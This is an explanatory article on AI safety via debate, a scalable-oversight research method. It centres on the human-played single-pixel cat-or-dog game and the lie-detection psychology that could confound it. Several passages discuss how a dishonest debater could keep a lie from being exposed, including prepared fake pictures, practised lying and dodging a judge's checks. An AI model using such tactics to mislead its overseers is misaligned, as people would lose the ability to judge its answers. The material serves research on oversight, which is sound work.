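# Human-played debate games with a less-informed judge: testing whether honesty wins

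## Why people play the part of the AI debaters

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue over a question, and a human judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei put the method forward in *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at the AI company OpenAI. They also described a version without AI, in which people play the two debaters, one of them has to lie, and the judge cannot see what they are arguing about. Researchers have since played such games over hidden pictures, physics questions and short stories to find out whether the honest player wins, and whether we can learn anything from such a win about AI systems trained to argue.

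### The supervision problem

Much of the training that makes a chatbot useful consists of people comparing its answers and rewarding the better one, which only works if they can tell which is better. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to copy. For others, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. Few people can do a backflip, but almost anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed one. For still other tasks, the answer can look fine but contain a flaw that the person will not notice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of a system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need so long to check that such a contract does what the client wanted that grading even one would be too expensive.

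Rewarding whatever looks right also means that training reduces only the errors that the reviewer catches. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when AI systems do research, the mistakes left over tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Telling people to check harder may not help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had participants research an AI system's answers online, and the participants became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

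Researchers call the search for something better "scalable oversight". *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) defines it as finding training methods that use AI's growing abilities to help people give accurate feedback to systems beyond human level. Debate is one such method. In the contract example, a second system would look for flaws and point to a few suspicious lines, and the person would have to judge only those lines.

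### The debate game and its central claim

In its simplest form the game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.

In this zero-sum game, one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge follows an instruction such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing".

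Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no reply that would change the judge's mind, it resigns and Bali wins. A judge who had stopped the debate one statement earlier would have picked Alaska.

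The debate is designed so that this judge never hears about beaches or prices, because the full set of points and counterpoints would be far too large for a person to go through. If both debaters are strong and can predict which objections would work, they leave out only the objections that would not have changed the result. The paper compares this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals play the game to the end and count the score.

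In the 2018 design, the judge stayed silent until the verdict. Irving later called this obviously the wrong approach in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). He said judges need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood something.

The method rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They reason that a liar's statements must be consistent with each other and with whatever facts the judge can check, so each new statement gives the opponent another place to attack. Under the rules they have in mind, refuting one argument is enough to win, even if the other side made several.

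In another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes a dishonest debater who claims that quantum computers can quickly solve a large class of hard problems. The honest debater asks for the algorithm, and a liar who cannot name one will probably lose. If the liar makes one up, the lie becomes much more specific, and the honest debater can question its details until the dispute comes down to a piece of algebra that the judge can check.

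Debate's central claim could fail for some judges. Someone who already believes the false answer, for example, may ignore even a good correction. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. It improves the judgment of someone who is biased but willing to adjust, and worsens that of someone who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, because the debaters learn to supply the confirmation. They offer, as an intuition, that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they did not know on which side people fall. In 2025 the Google DeepMind report still treated the claim as an open question.

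### People in place of AI systems

The obvious test would have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In 2018 nobody could run it with real arguments, because language models were too weak to argue a side. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which publicly announced the method, described language modelling at the time as "insufficient for this task", and OpenAI's own AI experiment did not use language.

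Irving and Askell argued against waiting, because debate could fail either if machine learning does not find good strategies or if people are poor judges, and the second possibility can be studied without any machine learning. They proposed that people fill all three roles. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine, though here the replacement would not be secret. The experiment then becomes ordinary social science, and they wanted social scientists to run it. It would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest.

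The researchers also expected knowledge about human judges to keep some of its value as AI algorithms change, because people will not change. They thought a finding that one debate format is reliably better than another was more likely to hold for advanced AI systems than a finding, however confident, that a given format leads to the truth. If debate failed with people in every role, researchers would learn this early enough to try something else.

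Language models can now argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that language models shifted people's political views more than elite competitive debaters did, including four world champions.

### "Knows more" in place of "thinks better"

Debate is meant for debaters who are more capable than the judge, but human debaters are on average no smarter than human judges. If the two debaters and the judge have the same abilities and the same facts, the judge might as well answer the question alone.

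Irving and colleagues get around this by showing the debaters something the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can pass on. In their words, "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'". In their single-pixel game, for example, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees at most one pixel from each debater. The difference between what the debaters know and what the judge knows is the information gap. Such a gap can also exist without a hidden object, as when two physicists argue in front of a layperson.

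The debaters must be able to show the judge some revealed evidence, a small piece of the hidden material that the judge can trust to be genuine, such as the pixel or a verbatim quote. If two people argue about how a coin landed and the judge never sees the coin, no amount of arguing will help the judge decide who is right. The dishonest debater may lie about everything except the revealed evidence.

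Irving and Askell also set some conditions on the question. The experimenter has to know the right answer to score the result. The wrong answer has to be plausible, because otherwise the honest debater wins for reasons unrelated to debate. The full argument for the right answer has to be too long to fit into the debate, because if one player could write out a complete proof, the other's arguments would not matter.

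An information gap is easy to create and describe, but it only partly stands in for the advantage a superhuman system would have over its judge. As the Google DeepMind report points out, it leaves the judge's ability to reason intact, whereas a superhuman system would probably also reason better than the judge and be more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues make a similar criticism and would like experiments to use a gap in several abilities at once. Now that AI debaters exist, researchers no longer need to use an information gap as a substitute. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing from their human judges and had a strong model argue in front of people with no expertise in the subject.

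The human games therefore test only whether a judge can use an argument to work out facts they cannot see. Supervising a superhuman system would also require following reasoning the judge could not have produced, which a game about a hidden photograph does not test.

### Why one player has to lie

In the form of debate that Irving and colleagues intend for AI, neither debater has to lie. Each picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage because the scheme does not explicitly train any system to deceive. They hope that both debaters will end up arguing for the truth because that is how to win.

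Letting human debaters choose which answer to defend would ruin the experiment. Many people prefer telling the truth even when a lie might win, while an AI system trained only to win may have no such preference. Two truthful players would agree that the picture shows a cat, the judge would be right every time, and nobody would learn whether a good lie could have succeeded. The experimenter therefore assigns the roles at random, so that the honest debater has to argue for the correct answer and the dishonest debater for a wrong one. This also makes the results easy to interpret, because the judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins.

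### From an honest win to an honest system

Irving and colleagues argue that if the honest debater wins against any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained until it plays the best strategy would become honest.

The experiment forces one side to lie, but its conclusion should also hold in the real scheme, where debaters can choose whether to lie. Suppose that honest play wins 80% of debates against the best liar, and that two honest debaters give the same answer and tie, which counts as half a win each. If a system lies in 30% of its debates, an opponent that is always honest scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. That is more than half, so the system would do better by lying less. The same holds for any share of lies above zero, provided that honest play beats the best lie more than half the time. Training that rewards winning would then push the system towards honesty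 without anyone having to tell it which answers are true.

An honest strategy h beats a dishonest strategy d in front of a particular judge with some probability p(h, d). The inference requires an h for which p(h, d) stays above one half for every possible d, including the most effective lie anyone could come up with, but an experiment measures p only for the people who took part. A weak dishonest player makes honesty's measured win rate too high, and a weak honest player makes it too low. The win rate alone does not show which error is larger.

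Irving and Askell worried mainly that human debaters would lie badly. Honesty might seem to win among debaters picked at random, even though more practised players would have learned to lie successfully. People may lie badly because they dislike it or have never had to do it for long, and experts may have practised only trying to tell the truth about their subject. A person may also reveal a lie through a tell, such as a delay before answering, that an AI debater might not have. Irving and Askell suggest training the debaters, letting them practise against each other and keeping those who win most. Even then, they concede, the players might miss a better dishonest strategy.

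Irving still held this view three years later. He told AXRP that he would not feel very safe with a malicious debater that failed only because it understood the judge poorly. He wanted safety to come from the game itself, with honesty as the equilibrium between skilled players. An honest player's win over an unskilled human liar does not show that the game has this equilibrium.

The players also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies the other cannot refute. This is easy to arrange with AI, because both debaters can be copies of one system, but an experimenter working with people has to find two players of similar skill.

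Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not lead debaters to it. Real systems only come close to best play, and Irving and colleagues admit that their hope that near-best play will also be honest is "far from a solid argument". In one failure they say could happen, both debaters become honest and lose the habit of exposing lies because there are none to expose, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said of the chain from a winning strategy to a trustworthy system, "Those are large assumptions." Games between people can provide evidence about the part of that chain that concerns judges, but not about whether training is stable, which is a question about machine learning.

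## Setting up the hidden-picture game

The single-pixel game needs three people and a photograph of a cat or a dog. OpenAI published it in May 2018, alongside the debate proposal, as a website where anyone could play.

Irving and colleagues had already run a wordless version in which computer programs argued over handwritten digits by showing pixels to an image classifier. Photographs of cats and dogs were the next step up in difficulty. The researchers expected arguments about such pictures to need language and common sense, so at the time they had to use people.

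### The rules

The game runs in this order:

1. The players pick a photograph of a cat or a dog, ideally at random.
2. The two debaters look at the photograph. The judge sees a blank area in its place.
3. A coin flip decides which debater has to lie. The honest debater argues for the animal in the picture, and the dishonest debater argues for the other one.
4. The debaters talk to the judge, either in the same room or over a text channel. Anything they say may be false.
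5. As they talk, they can draw rectangles on the photograph to show where something is. The judge sees these rectangles on a blank background.
6. Each debater may reveal one pixel over the whole game. The judge sees its true colour, which the debaters cannot fake.
7. The judge decides which debater is telling the truth.

Flipping the coin after choosing the picture prevents the debaters from picking a photograph that suits their side.

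When a debater selects a rectangle in the image, the judge sees a blank screen showing only where the selected area is, as Askell described in a 2018 talk. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie* (2018) wrongly says that the debaters take turns revealing small rectangular parts of the image. If they did, the honest debater could end the game by drawing one rectangle around the animal's face. MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* correctly says that the players highlight parts of the image, but this could give a reader the same wrong idea.

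A rectangle gives the judge a position, a size and a shape, but does not show what is inside it. A debater can draw one around a patch of carpet and call it a nose. Rectangles are claims, like the words that go with them, and only the pixel counts as revealed evidence. They still help the judge because they make claims precise. A debater who has drawn both eyes and the nose cannot easily move them later, and the judge can check whether the three would fit on one face.

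The published versions differ on when the debaters may reveal their pixels. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues let each debater reveal at any point. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell moved the reveal to the end of the debate, and Askell's talk describes the same rule. Revealing early can end the game as soon as someone tells a provable lie. But a debater who reveals a pixel early and fails to convince the judge cannot disprove anything the opponent says afterwards. Holding both pixels until the end avoids this problem but gives the dishonest debater more time to repair a story. Neither publication compares the two rules, so an experimenter would have to pick one and explain it to all three players beforehand.

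Irving and colleagues suggest a similar game with a hidden Wikipedia page in place of the picture. Only the debaters can read the page, and they can reveal one word of it instead of one pixel.

OpenAI's announcement still links to the game's website, which may no longer work, but the code is public on the software-sharing site GitHub as OpenAI's *Single pixel debate game*. It is labelled "archive", so users should expect no updates, but its licence lets anyone copy and change it. Running it requires an account with Firebase, which hosts the site and stores the games, and either a key for searching Flickr photographs or another source of pictures. Ecosyste.ms' *girving / pixel*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, lists another copy under Irving's own GitHub account. A group could also play without the software, using a photograph and a blank sheet of the same size, if a neutral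 fourth person reads out the colour of each revealed pixel.

### The green eye and the blade of grass

Irving and colleagues describe a game about a photograph of a cat. The honest debater draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The dishonest debater, who is arguing for a dog, cannot admit that this is an eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass.

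Revealing the green spot now wouldn't help the judge decide, because both debaters already agree that it is green. The honest debater needs to find a spot that would be one colour if the picture showed an eye there and another if it showed a blade of grass.

A blade of grass is long and thin, while an eye is small and has fur around it. The honest debater therefore draws a thin rectangle and points out that if the spot were grass, there would be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dishonest debater can say that there is green at one end, but the honest debater could disprove this by revealing a pixel there. Alternatively, the dishonest debater can admit that there is no green and explain why the grass stops, perhaps by claiming that the dog's paw covers the rest of the blade. The honest debater can then ask what colour the paw is and where it ends.

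The debate continues like this until the debaters disagree about one pixel and the dishonest debater has no plausible explanation left. The honest debater then reveals that pixel and wins.

### The floppy ear and the bricks

The second published example uses a photograph of a puppy with long, floppy ears in front of a brick wall. OpenAI used it in its announcement, and Askell goes through it in both her talk and her article with Irving.

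The honest debater draws a rectangle around one of the ears and says that the animal is a dog with a long, floppy ear. The dishonest debater answers that it is a cat and draws a smaller rectangle around a part of the same ear that looks pointed. This is a fairly good lie because the outline there does resemble a cat's ear.

The honest debater admits that the shape looks like an ear sloping to the right, but argues that if it were a whole ear, part of the head would have to be next to it. The honest debater draws a rectangle where the head should be and says that it contains brick. The dishonest debater replies that the ear is sticking out from behind some bricks.

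That reply explains the missing head, but it commits the dishonest debater to a new claim, that the bricks are in front of the animal. The honest debater says that the dog is in front of the bricks. If it were behind them, there would be a visible edge where the bricks begin to cover it. The honest debater draws a rectangle where this edge would be and says that the whole area is the same colour, and the dishonest debater resigns.

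Neither debater has revealed a pixel by this point in the transcript, but the possibility of a reveal was enough to stop the dishonest debater's story. To continue it, the dishonest debater would have had to say that part of that last rectangle was brick-coloured, and the honest debater could have revealed a pixel from that part.

The honest debater's last claim has a small weakness because the judge cannot tell from one pixel whether a whole area is the same colour. The claim would be easier to test if the honest debater also named the colour. If they said the area was light brown throughout, for example, a single red pixel would disprove it. Naming colours as specifically as possible makes the pixel more useful to the judge.

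OpenAI chose both examples to explain the game, and the honest side wins each one. They show how the game can expose a lie, but not how often it does. A more skilled dishonest debater might not have claimed that the ear was behind the bricks.

### Why one pixel can be enough

Each debater may reveal only one pixel of a photograph that contains hundreds of thousands. Irving and colleagues argue that this limit hardly matters, because a debater can also describe a pixel's colour in words.

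Suppose the honest debater says that a certain pixel is black. The dishonest debater can see the photograph and knows whether this is true. If it were false, the dishonest debater could reveal that pixel, prove the claim wrong and win. A dishonest debater who doesn't reveal it has in effect accepted the claim, which Irving and colleagues call "an admission that Alice [the debater who made the claim] is telling the truth". The honest debater can establish the colours of ten or fifty pixels in this way without revealing any of them. They say the remaining limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge can understand it.

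The argument also limits what the dishonest debater can say. Each false statement about a colour gives the honest debater a chance to end the game, so the safest lies are about what the colours mean, and one pixel may not settle a dispute about meaning.

This reasoning works only if the judge knows about it. A judge who has not thought about why a debater would save a pixel may treat an unchallenged claim as just another unproven statement. The judge must also treat one proven lie as decisive, which Irving and colleagues worry people will find unnatural. If a debater makes one moving argument and one weaker one, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to still believe the moving one. They say judges may need explicit instructions to treat a single lie as decisive.

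The debaters also need a way to narrow a disagreement about the whole picture to one about a single pixel. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the honest debater as pinning the dishonest one down to smaller and smaller regions. Irving and colleagues give an exact version of this method for a different problem, counting the prime numbers in a large range. One debater states the total. If it is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, so the other debater picks that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number. The judge only needs to add and subtract along the way and check whether the final number is prime.

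The same procedure can be applied to a picture. The following numbers are only an illustration, not a record of a real game. A picture that is 512 pixels wide and 512 pixels high has 2⁹ × 2⁹ = 2¹⁸ pixels, or 262,144. Suppose that 100,000 of them are black and the dishonest debater says that 120,000 are. The honest debater asks for separate counts for the left and right halves. The two counts have to add up to 120,000, or the judge will notice the mistake, so at least one of them must be false. If the true counts are 70,000 and 30,000, the dishonest debater might answer 70,000 and 50,000. The honest debater then picks the right half and asks for its top and bottom separately. Each answer halves the area in dispute:

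| Number of halvings | Pixels still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 262,144 |
| 1 | 131,072 |
| 6 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 64 |
| 18 | 1 |

After 18 halvings, the dishonest debater is making a false claim about the colour of one pixel, and the honest debater reveals that pixel. A picture with n pixels takes log₂ n halvings, rounded up, so doubling both the width and the height adds only two halvings.

The calculation depends on the dishonest debater giving a definite count at every step. An answer such as "roughly half of them, I think" would stop the process, unless the judge treats a refusal to commit as a reason to rule against that debater. The debaters would also first have to turn their disagreement about cats and dogs into one about colours, because the process works on counts of black pixels.

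People do not play like this, because nobody can count 100,000 pixels by eye, and a person who can see the whole picture can usually go straight to the part that matters. In the game about the floppy ear, the fourth rectangle made the dishonest debater resign. The calculation shows only that the size of the picture need not be an obstacle.

### Nine criteria for a good task

Irving and Askell list nine criteria for choosing a task for human debates and check the single-pixel game against most of them. The game does well on the first five and badly on several of the others.

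| Criterion | Does the single-pixel game meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The experimenter knows the true answer | Yes. It is obvious to anyone who sees the photograph. |
| 2. The false answer is plausible | Yes. A judge who sees one or two pixels could believe almost anything. |
| 3. The debaters know more than the judge | Yes. Only they see the photograph. |
| 4. A full argument would be too long for the debate | Yes. It would be a huge list of pixels and how they relate. |
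| 5. The judge can check some facts | Yes. The revealed pixels are genuine. |
| 6. There are no tells | No. The judge can easily make a human liar give themselves away. |
| 7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for reliable statistics | Partly. Photographs are unlimited, but players are not. |
| 8. The task involves known human biases (optional) | No. Cats and dogs have no obvious connection to any. |
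| 9. The task is realistic (ideally) | No. It is quite unlike the work people want AI to do. |

The game meets the fourth criterion only if it has a time limit. The argument about unspent pixels implies that, without a limit, the honest debater could read out the colour of every pixel and the judge could reconstruct the picture. At one pixel per second, this would take about 73 hours for a picture of 512 by 512. But people can often recognise an animal in a much smaller image. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 has 1,024 pixels, which the honest debater could read out in 17 minutes. A debate that long might end up testing the judge's patience and ability to reconstruct a picture instead of their ability to judge an argument.

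On the seventh criterion, Irving and Askell mention only the endless supply of images. Finding enough people is a greater problem, because each game takes three players' time and produces only a single win or loss. Researchers comparing several versions of the rules would need many games of each.

In her talk, Askell separates the requirements that seemed "pretty essential" from those that would be nice to have. The single-pixel game meets every essential requirement except that there be no tells.

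Few people care whether a stranger's photograph shows a cat or a dog, so a judge has no reason to resist the right answer. This lack of bias limits what even a perfect result could prove. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for difficult moral questions. They propose testing debate on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether the bias changes when the debate has two or three steps instead of one.

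Irving and Askell suggest one such subject. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés, some with white-sounding names and some with African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed an applicant's chance of a callback, even though the résumés were otherwise identical. In a debate over whether to call an applicant back, one debater could point out that the other's argument relies on the name. The experimenter would only need to know that the name should make no difference, not who deserved the job.

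Irving and Askell admit that it may not be possible to meet all nine criteria. For instance, a question with a clear answer may be too easy, while a realistic question may require debaters who are hard to find. They suggest starting with artificial tasks and moving gradually towards realistic ones. The single-pixel game was their first prototype.

### How the informal games turned out

People at OpenAI played the game among themselves. The honest side "tends to win", according to the announcement, and wins "most of the time", according to the 2019 article. The 2018 paper describes lying as "extremely difficult" if the debaters know how to play. Askell told her audience that the debates were "fairly good" at giving judges accurate beliefs.

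None of these accounts gives the number of games, the number of participants or the honest debater's win rate. There were probably few games, since Irving told the Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2019 that OpenAI had so far run only "a very small, informal number" of debates with people in all three roles, a count that included debates between experts on other subjects.

The word "usually" is hard to interpret without counts. If the honest debater had won eight games out of ten, for example, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and if it were below 50%, lying would be the better strategy.

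OpenAI's players usually limited how many questions the judge could ask, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly. The announcement does not include the exact limit or the dishonest debater's results without it. The honest side's record therefore depends partly on a rule that others cannot reproduce exactly.

Irving and colleagues left a formal test of the single-pixel game to future work. A year later, Irving and Askell were wary of running one without more careful experimental design. They could not tell whether the result would carry over to a trained AI system.

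## Why quick questions expose a person who is lying

Irving and Askell worried that a judge could get the single-pixel game right without weighing any arguments. Their example in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is a judge who gives each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest debater just describes the picture, while the dishonest debater has to invent an animal on the spot, and a person may find it hard to lie fluently at that speed. The judge correctly picks the debater with the longer list.

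Irving and Askell say that this trick ruins the game, and that the problem is worse because the trick favours the honest player. An experimenter who hopes honesty wins could easily mistake the result for evidence that debate works.

### What the dishonest debater has to work out

Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the judge asks about the ears. The honest debater only has to look. The dishonest debater has to invent ears that a dog might have, place them in the picture, make sure they fit everything said so far, and consider whether the honest debater could disprove them by revealing a pixel. The dishonest debater also has to choose which true details to mention, since the brick wall is safe but an accurate description of the nose might convince the judge that the animal is a cat.

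Staying consistent gets harder for a liar with every answer, because each new detail has to fit all the earlier ones. Among n details there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so five details make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. This is a rough guide, since many pairs, such as the colour of the wall and the length of the tail, could hardly conflict. The honest debater doesn't have to check for conflicts, because the details of a real photograph never contradict each other.

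One group that played the game in 2018 thought the honest side had something of an advantage when everyone could talk quickly. The honest player could point out the eyes, nose, mouth, ears and paws immediately, while the liar had to consider the risk of each statement, true or false. This was an impression from several games, not a count of wins.

A player in that group described two ways to help the liar. First, the liar could plan a fake picture before the debate and describe it as if it were the real one, although the planning time was not quite long enough for this. Second, the liar could be given an actual picture to work from. Software could alter the hidden photograph to look like the other animal, or search a collection for the real photograph of that animal most similar to the hidden one.

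The second idea would let both debaters read out details at about the same speed, so the liar would no longer lose for being slow. The liar's picture would still differ from the hidden photograph, and the honest debater could look for a pixel that proves it. The liar could therefore still lose for being wrong, which is what the experiment is supposed to test.

### How much slower people are when they lie

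Psychologists have often measured how long a lie takes. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 experiments that timed answers by computer, with 3,307 participants in total. In one common design, the Sheffield Lie Test, people answer yes-or-no questions about what they did that day, and the colour of the text tells them whether to lie or tell the truth.

Lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average. The effect size d was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Here, d is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower when they lie. None of the 114 experiments found a statistically significant difference in the other direction.

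A judge would not notice a delay of about a tenth of a second. The experiments could detect it only because each person gave at least 20 true and 20 false answers. In two older meta-analyses of interviews, the difference in response time was close to zero (d = 0.02 and 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues note that researchers often timed those interviews with stopwatches, took few measurements and did not ask people to answer quickly. They also warn that their result may not apply to face-to-face conversation.

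Yes-or-no questions also leave out most of the work that a dishonest debater has to do, because there is only one possible lie. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, showed people a coloured square and had them either name its colour or claim that it was a different one. Lying slowed people down more when they could choose between two or three false colours than when only one was available. It also slowed them down more when the researchers told them to lie than when they chose to. The single-pixel game has both features, since a coin flip decides who lies and the liar can make up almost anything. We should therefore expect a longer delay in the game than in a yes-or-no test, but we can't estimate how much longer from these experiments, because inventing a whole dog is much harder than naming a colour.

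### Whether pressure makes lies easier to spot

Some psychologists have tried to use the effort of lying to detect it in interviews. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) reviewed three techniques for this, which are giving the interviewee extra mental work, encouraging them to say more, and asking questions they did not expect. The 15-second question arguably does all three. In the studies reviewed, accuracy in classifying liars and truth tellers was 71% with these techniques, compared with 56% in standard interviews. Most of the gain was in catching liars, where accuracy rose from 47% to 67%.

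Other researchers dispute the size of this improvement. In *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) argued that the review mixed different kinds of outcome, relied on comparison groups with unusual results and included unreliable data. They reanalysed the same studies, separating human observers' judgments from statistical classifications, and found a much smaller advantage. Vrij and his colleagues replied in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* that both analyses show a modest improvement.

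The figure for human observers matters more for debate, because the judge has no statistical model to consult. According to ZME Science's *How to spot a liar*, Mac Giolla and Luke's 2020 review, *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, covered 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants and found that naive observers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

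Extra mental work does not seem to slow liars down more than truth tellers. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 experiments in which 792 participants answered questions under an added difficulty, such as remembering a string of letters or working in a foreign language. The added difficulty raised the average time for a true answer from 1,019 to 1,054 milliseconds, while the time for a lie stayed at about 1,200, so the gap narrowed slightly. Only one of the experiments put people under time pressure, and this did not widen the gap either.

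These results count against the simplest explanation of the 15-second question, that any pressure hurts liars more. But they come from tests with short answers, where a liar has little to invent. The truth tellers in those tests also usually had to rely on memory, whereas an honest debater can see the photograph and may find it easier to keep going under pressure.

The evidence is more favourable for questions that force a liar to invent something new. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes an experiment in which Vrij and others asked liars and truth tellers unexpected questions, such as asking them to draw the layout of a place. The liars had more trouble answering, and the researchers could classify 80% of the participants correctly. A judge makes a very similar request when asking both debaters to draw rectangles around the eyes, nose and paws. The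 time limit probably matters mainly because the dishonest debater has to describe the invention before finishing it.

### How much practice and preparation help

If lying is slow because it is unfamiliar, practice should make it faster. Two 2012 experiments tested this. In one, *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, Hu, Chen and Fu had 48 people press one key for their own name, birth date and home town and another key for someone else's. In some rounds they had to swap the keys and pretend to be the other person. Afterwards, one group repeated the task. A second group learned that slow answers had given them away and that they should lie faster. A third group received the same advice and then practised lying 360 times.

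*Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) used the Sheffield Lie Test with 42 students. For one group, the researchers raised the share of questions that required a lie from half to three quarters during the middle part of the experiment, then returned it to half. In the middle part, this group always had to lie on some questions, while the other questions still required equal numbers of lies and truths. The researchers could therefore compare practice at a particular lie with practice at lying in general.

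| Group and type of practice | Extra time for a lie before (ms) | Extra time for a lie after (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: advice only | 112 | 63 |
| Hu and colleagues: advice and 360 practice lies | 109 | 16 |
| Van Bockstaele and colleagues: other questions, while lying often | 222 | 53 |
| Van Bockstaele and colleagues: other questions, once lying was less frequent again | 222 | 180 |
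| Van Bockstaele and colleagues: the questions they had practised lying about | 111 | 24 |

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the group that only repeated the task did not improve, but with 360 practice lies, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The students in the other experiment also lied much faster while they were lying often, but this mostly wore off except on the questions they had practised. Both experiments had only about 15 people in each group, and the times varied widely from person to person.

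Not every experiment found that preparation helps. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) found that lies remained slower than truths no matter how prepared people were to deceive. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies missed the effect because their participants told as many truths as lies and so never got consistent practice at lying.

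A prepared story can have an even larger effect. Foerster and colleagues (2017), in *Lying upside-down*, sent people into a room with secret instructions to draw a triangle and a circle on a sheet of paper, tear it in half and hide the pieces. The participants then received a false alibi, in which they had switched on a computer and emailed a file from a USB stick. Afterwards they answered questions on a computer, some about the mission and some about their ordinary day. The colour of each question indicated whether they should answer "honestly", which for the mission meant sticking to the alibi, or give the opposite answer.

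The analysis covered 36 people. On questions about their day, they took longer to give false answers than true ones, a very large effect (effect size 2.31). On questions about the mission, they took longer to give true answers (effect size 1.87) and made more mistakes when they did. Fradera (2018) concludes in *Cognitive approach to lie detection rendered useless by made-up alibi* that a prepared alibi is enough to defeat this kind of lie detection.

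That conclusion is too strong for the single-pixel game. In both sets of questions, people answered more slowly when the colour meant they had to give the opposite answer, so the experiment shows that they had come to treat the alibi as their normal answer. It does not show that lying with an alibi is as quick as telling the truth with nothing to hide, and answers about the mission were slower overall than answers about the day. The participants also saw every question in advance, and the alibi covered all of them.

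A judge in the single-pixel game can ask about anything in the picture. A dishonest debater who has planned a fake dog can describe its ears and nose without much delay, but has to invent an answer to a question about its collar unless the plan included one. Likewise, when students practised lying, their improvement lasted only on the questions they had practised.

The dishonest debater also lacks one easy way to hide the delay. Suchotzki and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in which researchers explained the test or taught people how to beat it, and the difference in response time between lies and true answers almost disappeared (d = 0.13). One trick was to slow down the true answers until they took as long as the lies. That works only when the same person gives both, and in a debate the true answers come from the opponent, who has every reason to give them quickly.

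### Telling a slow liar from a false story

Delays, changes in the voice and failure to make eye contact are tells in a debater's delivery, which the judge could notice without understanding a word of the argument. A contradiction is in the argument's content, so if a debater puts the dog's nose on the left and later needs it on the right, the judge can find the mistake in a written transcript, no matter how confidently the debater spoke. Debate is meant to expose false stories through their content, so a judge who relies on delivery is not testing debate.

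In ordinary conversation, how people speak is only a weak sign of whether they are lying. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* describes a meta-analysis by Sporer and Schwandt of nine features of speech, including speed, pauses and errors, in 41 studies. Only two were reliably linked to lying. Liars spoke at a higher pitch (d = 0.27) and took longer to respond (d = 0.18). Judges with only these signs to go on would rarely do much better than guessing.

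But a debate judge has an advantage that interviewers usually lack. Suchotzki and colleagues note that no response is unique to lying, so detecting a lie always requires something to compare the answer with. In the single-pixel game, the honest debater provides that comparison by answering the same question about the same picture at the same time. A pause that means nothing by itself may stand out when the other player has just named eight details. Tells could therefore be more useful in debates than the interview studies suggest, which is one reason to limit the judge's questions.

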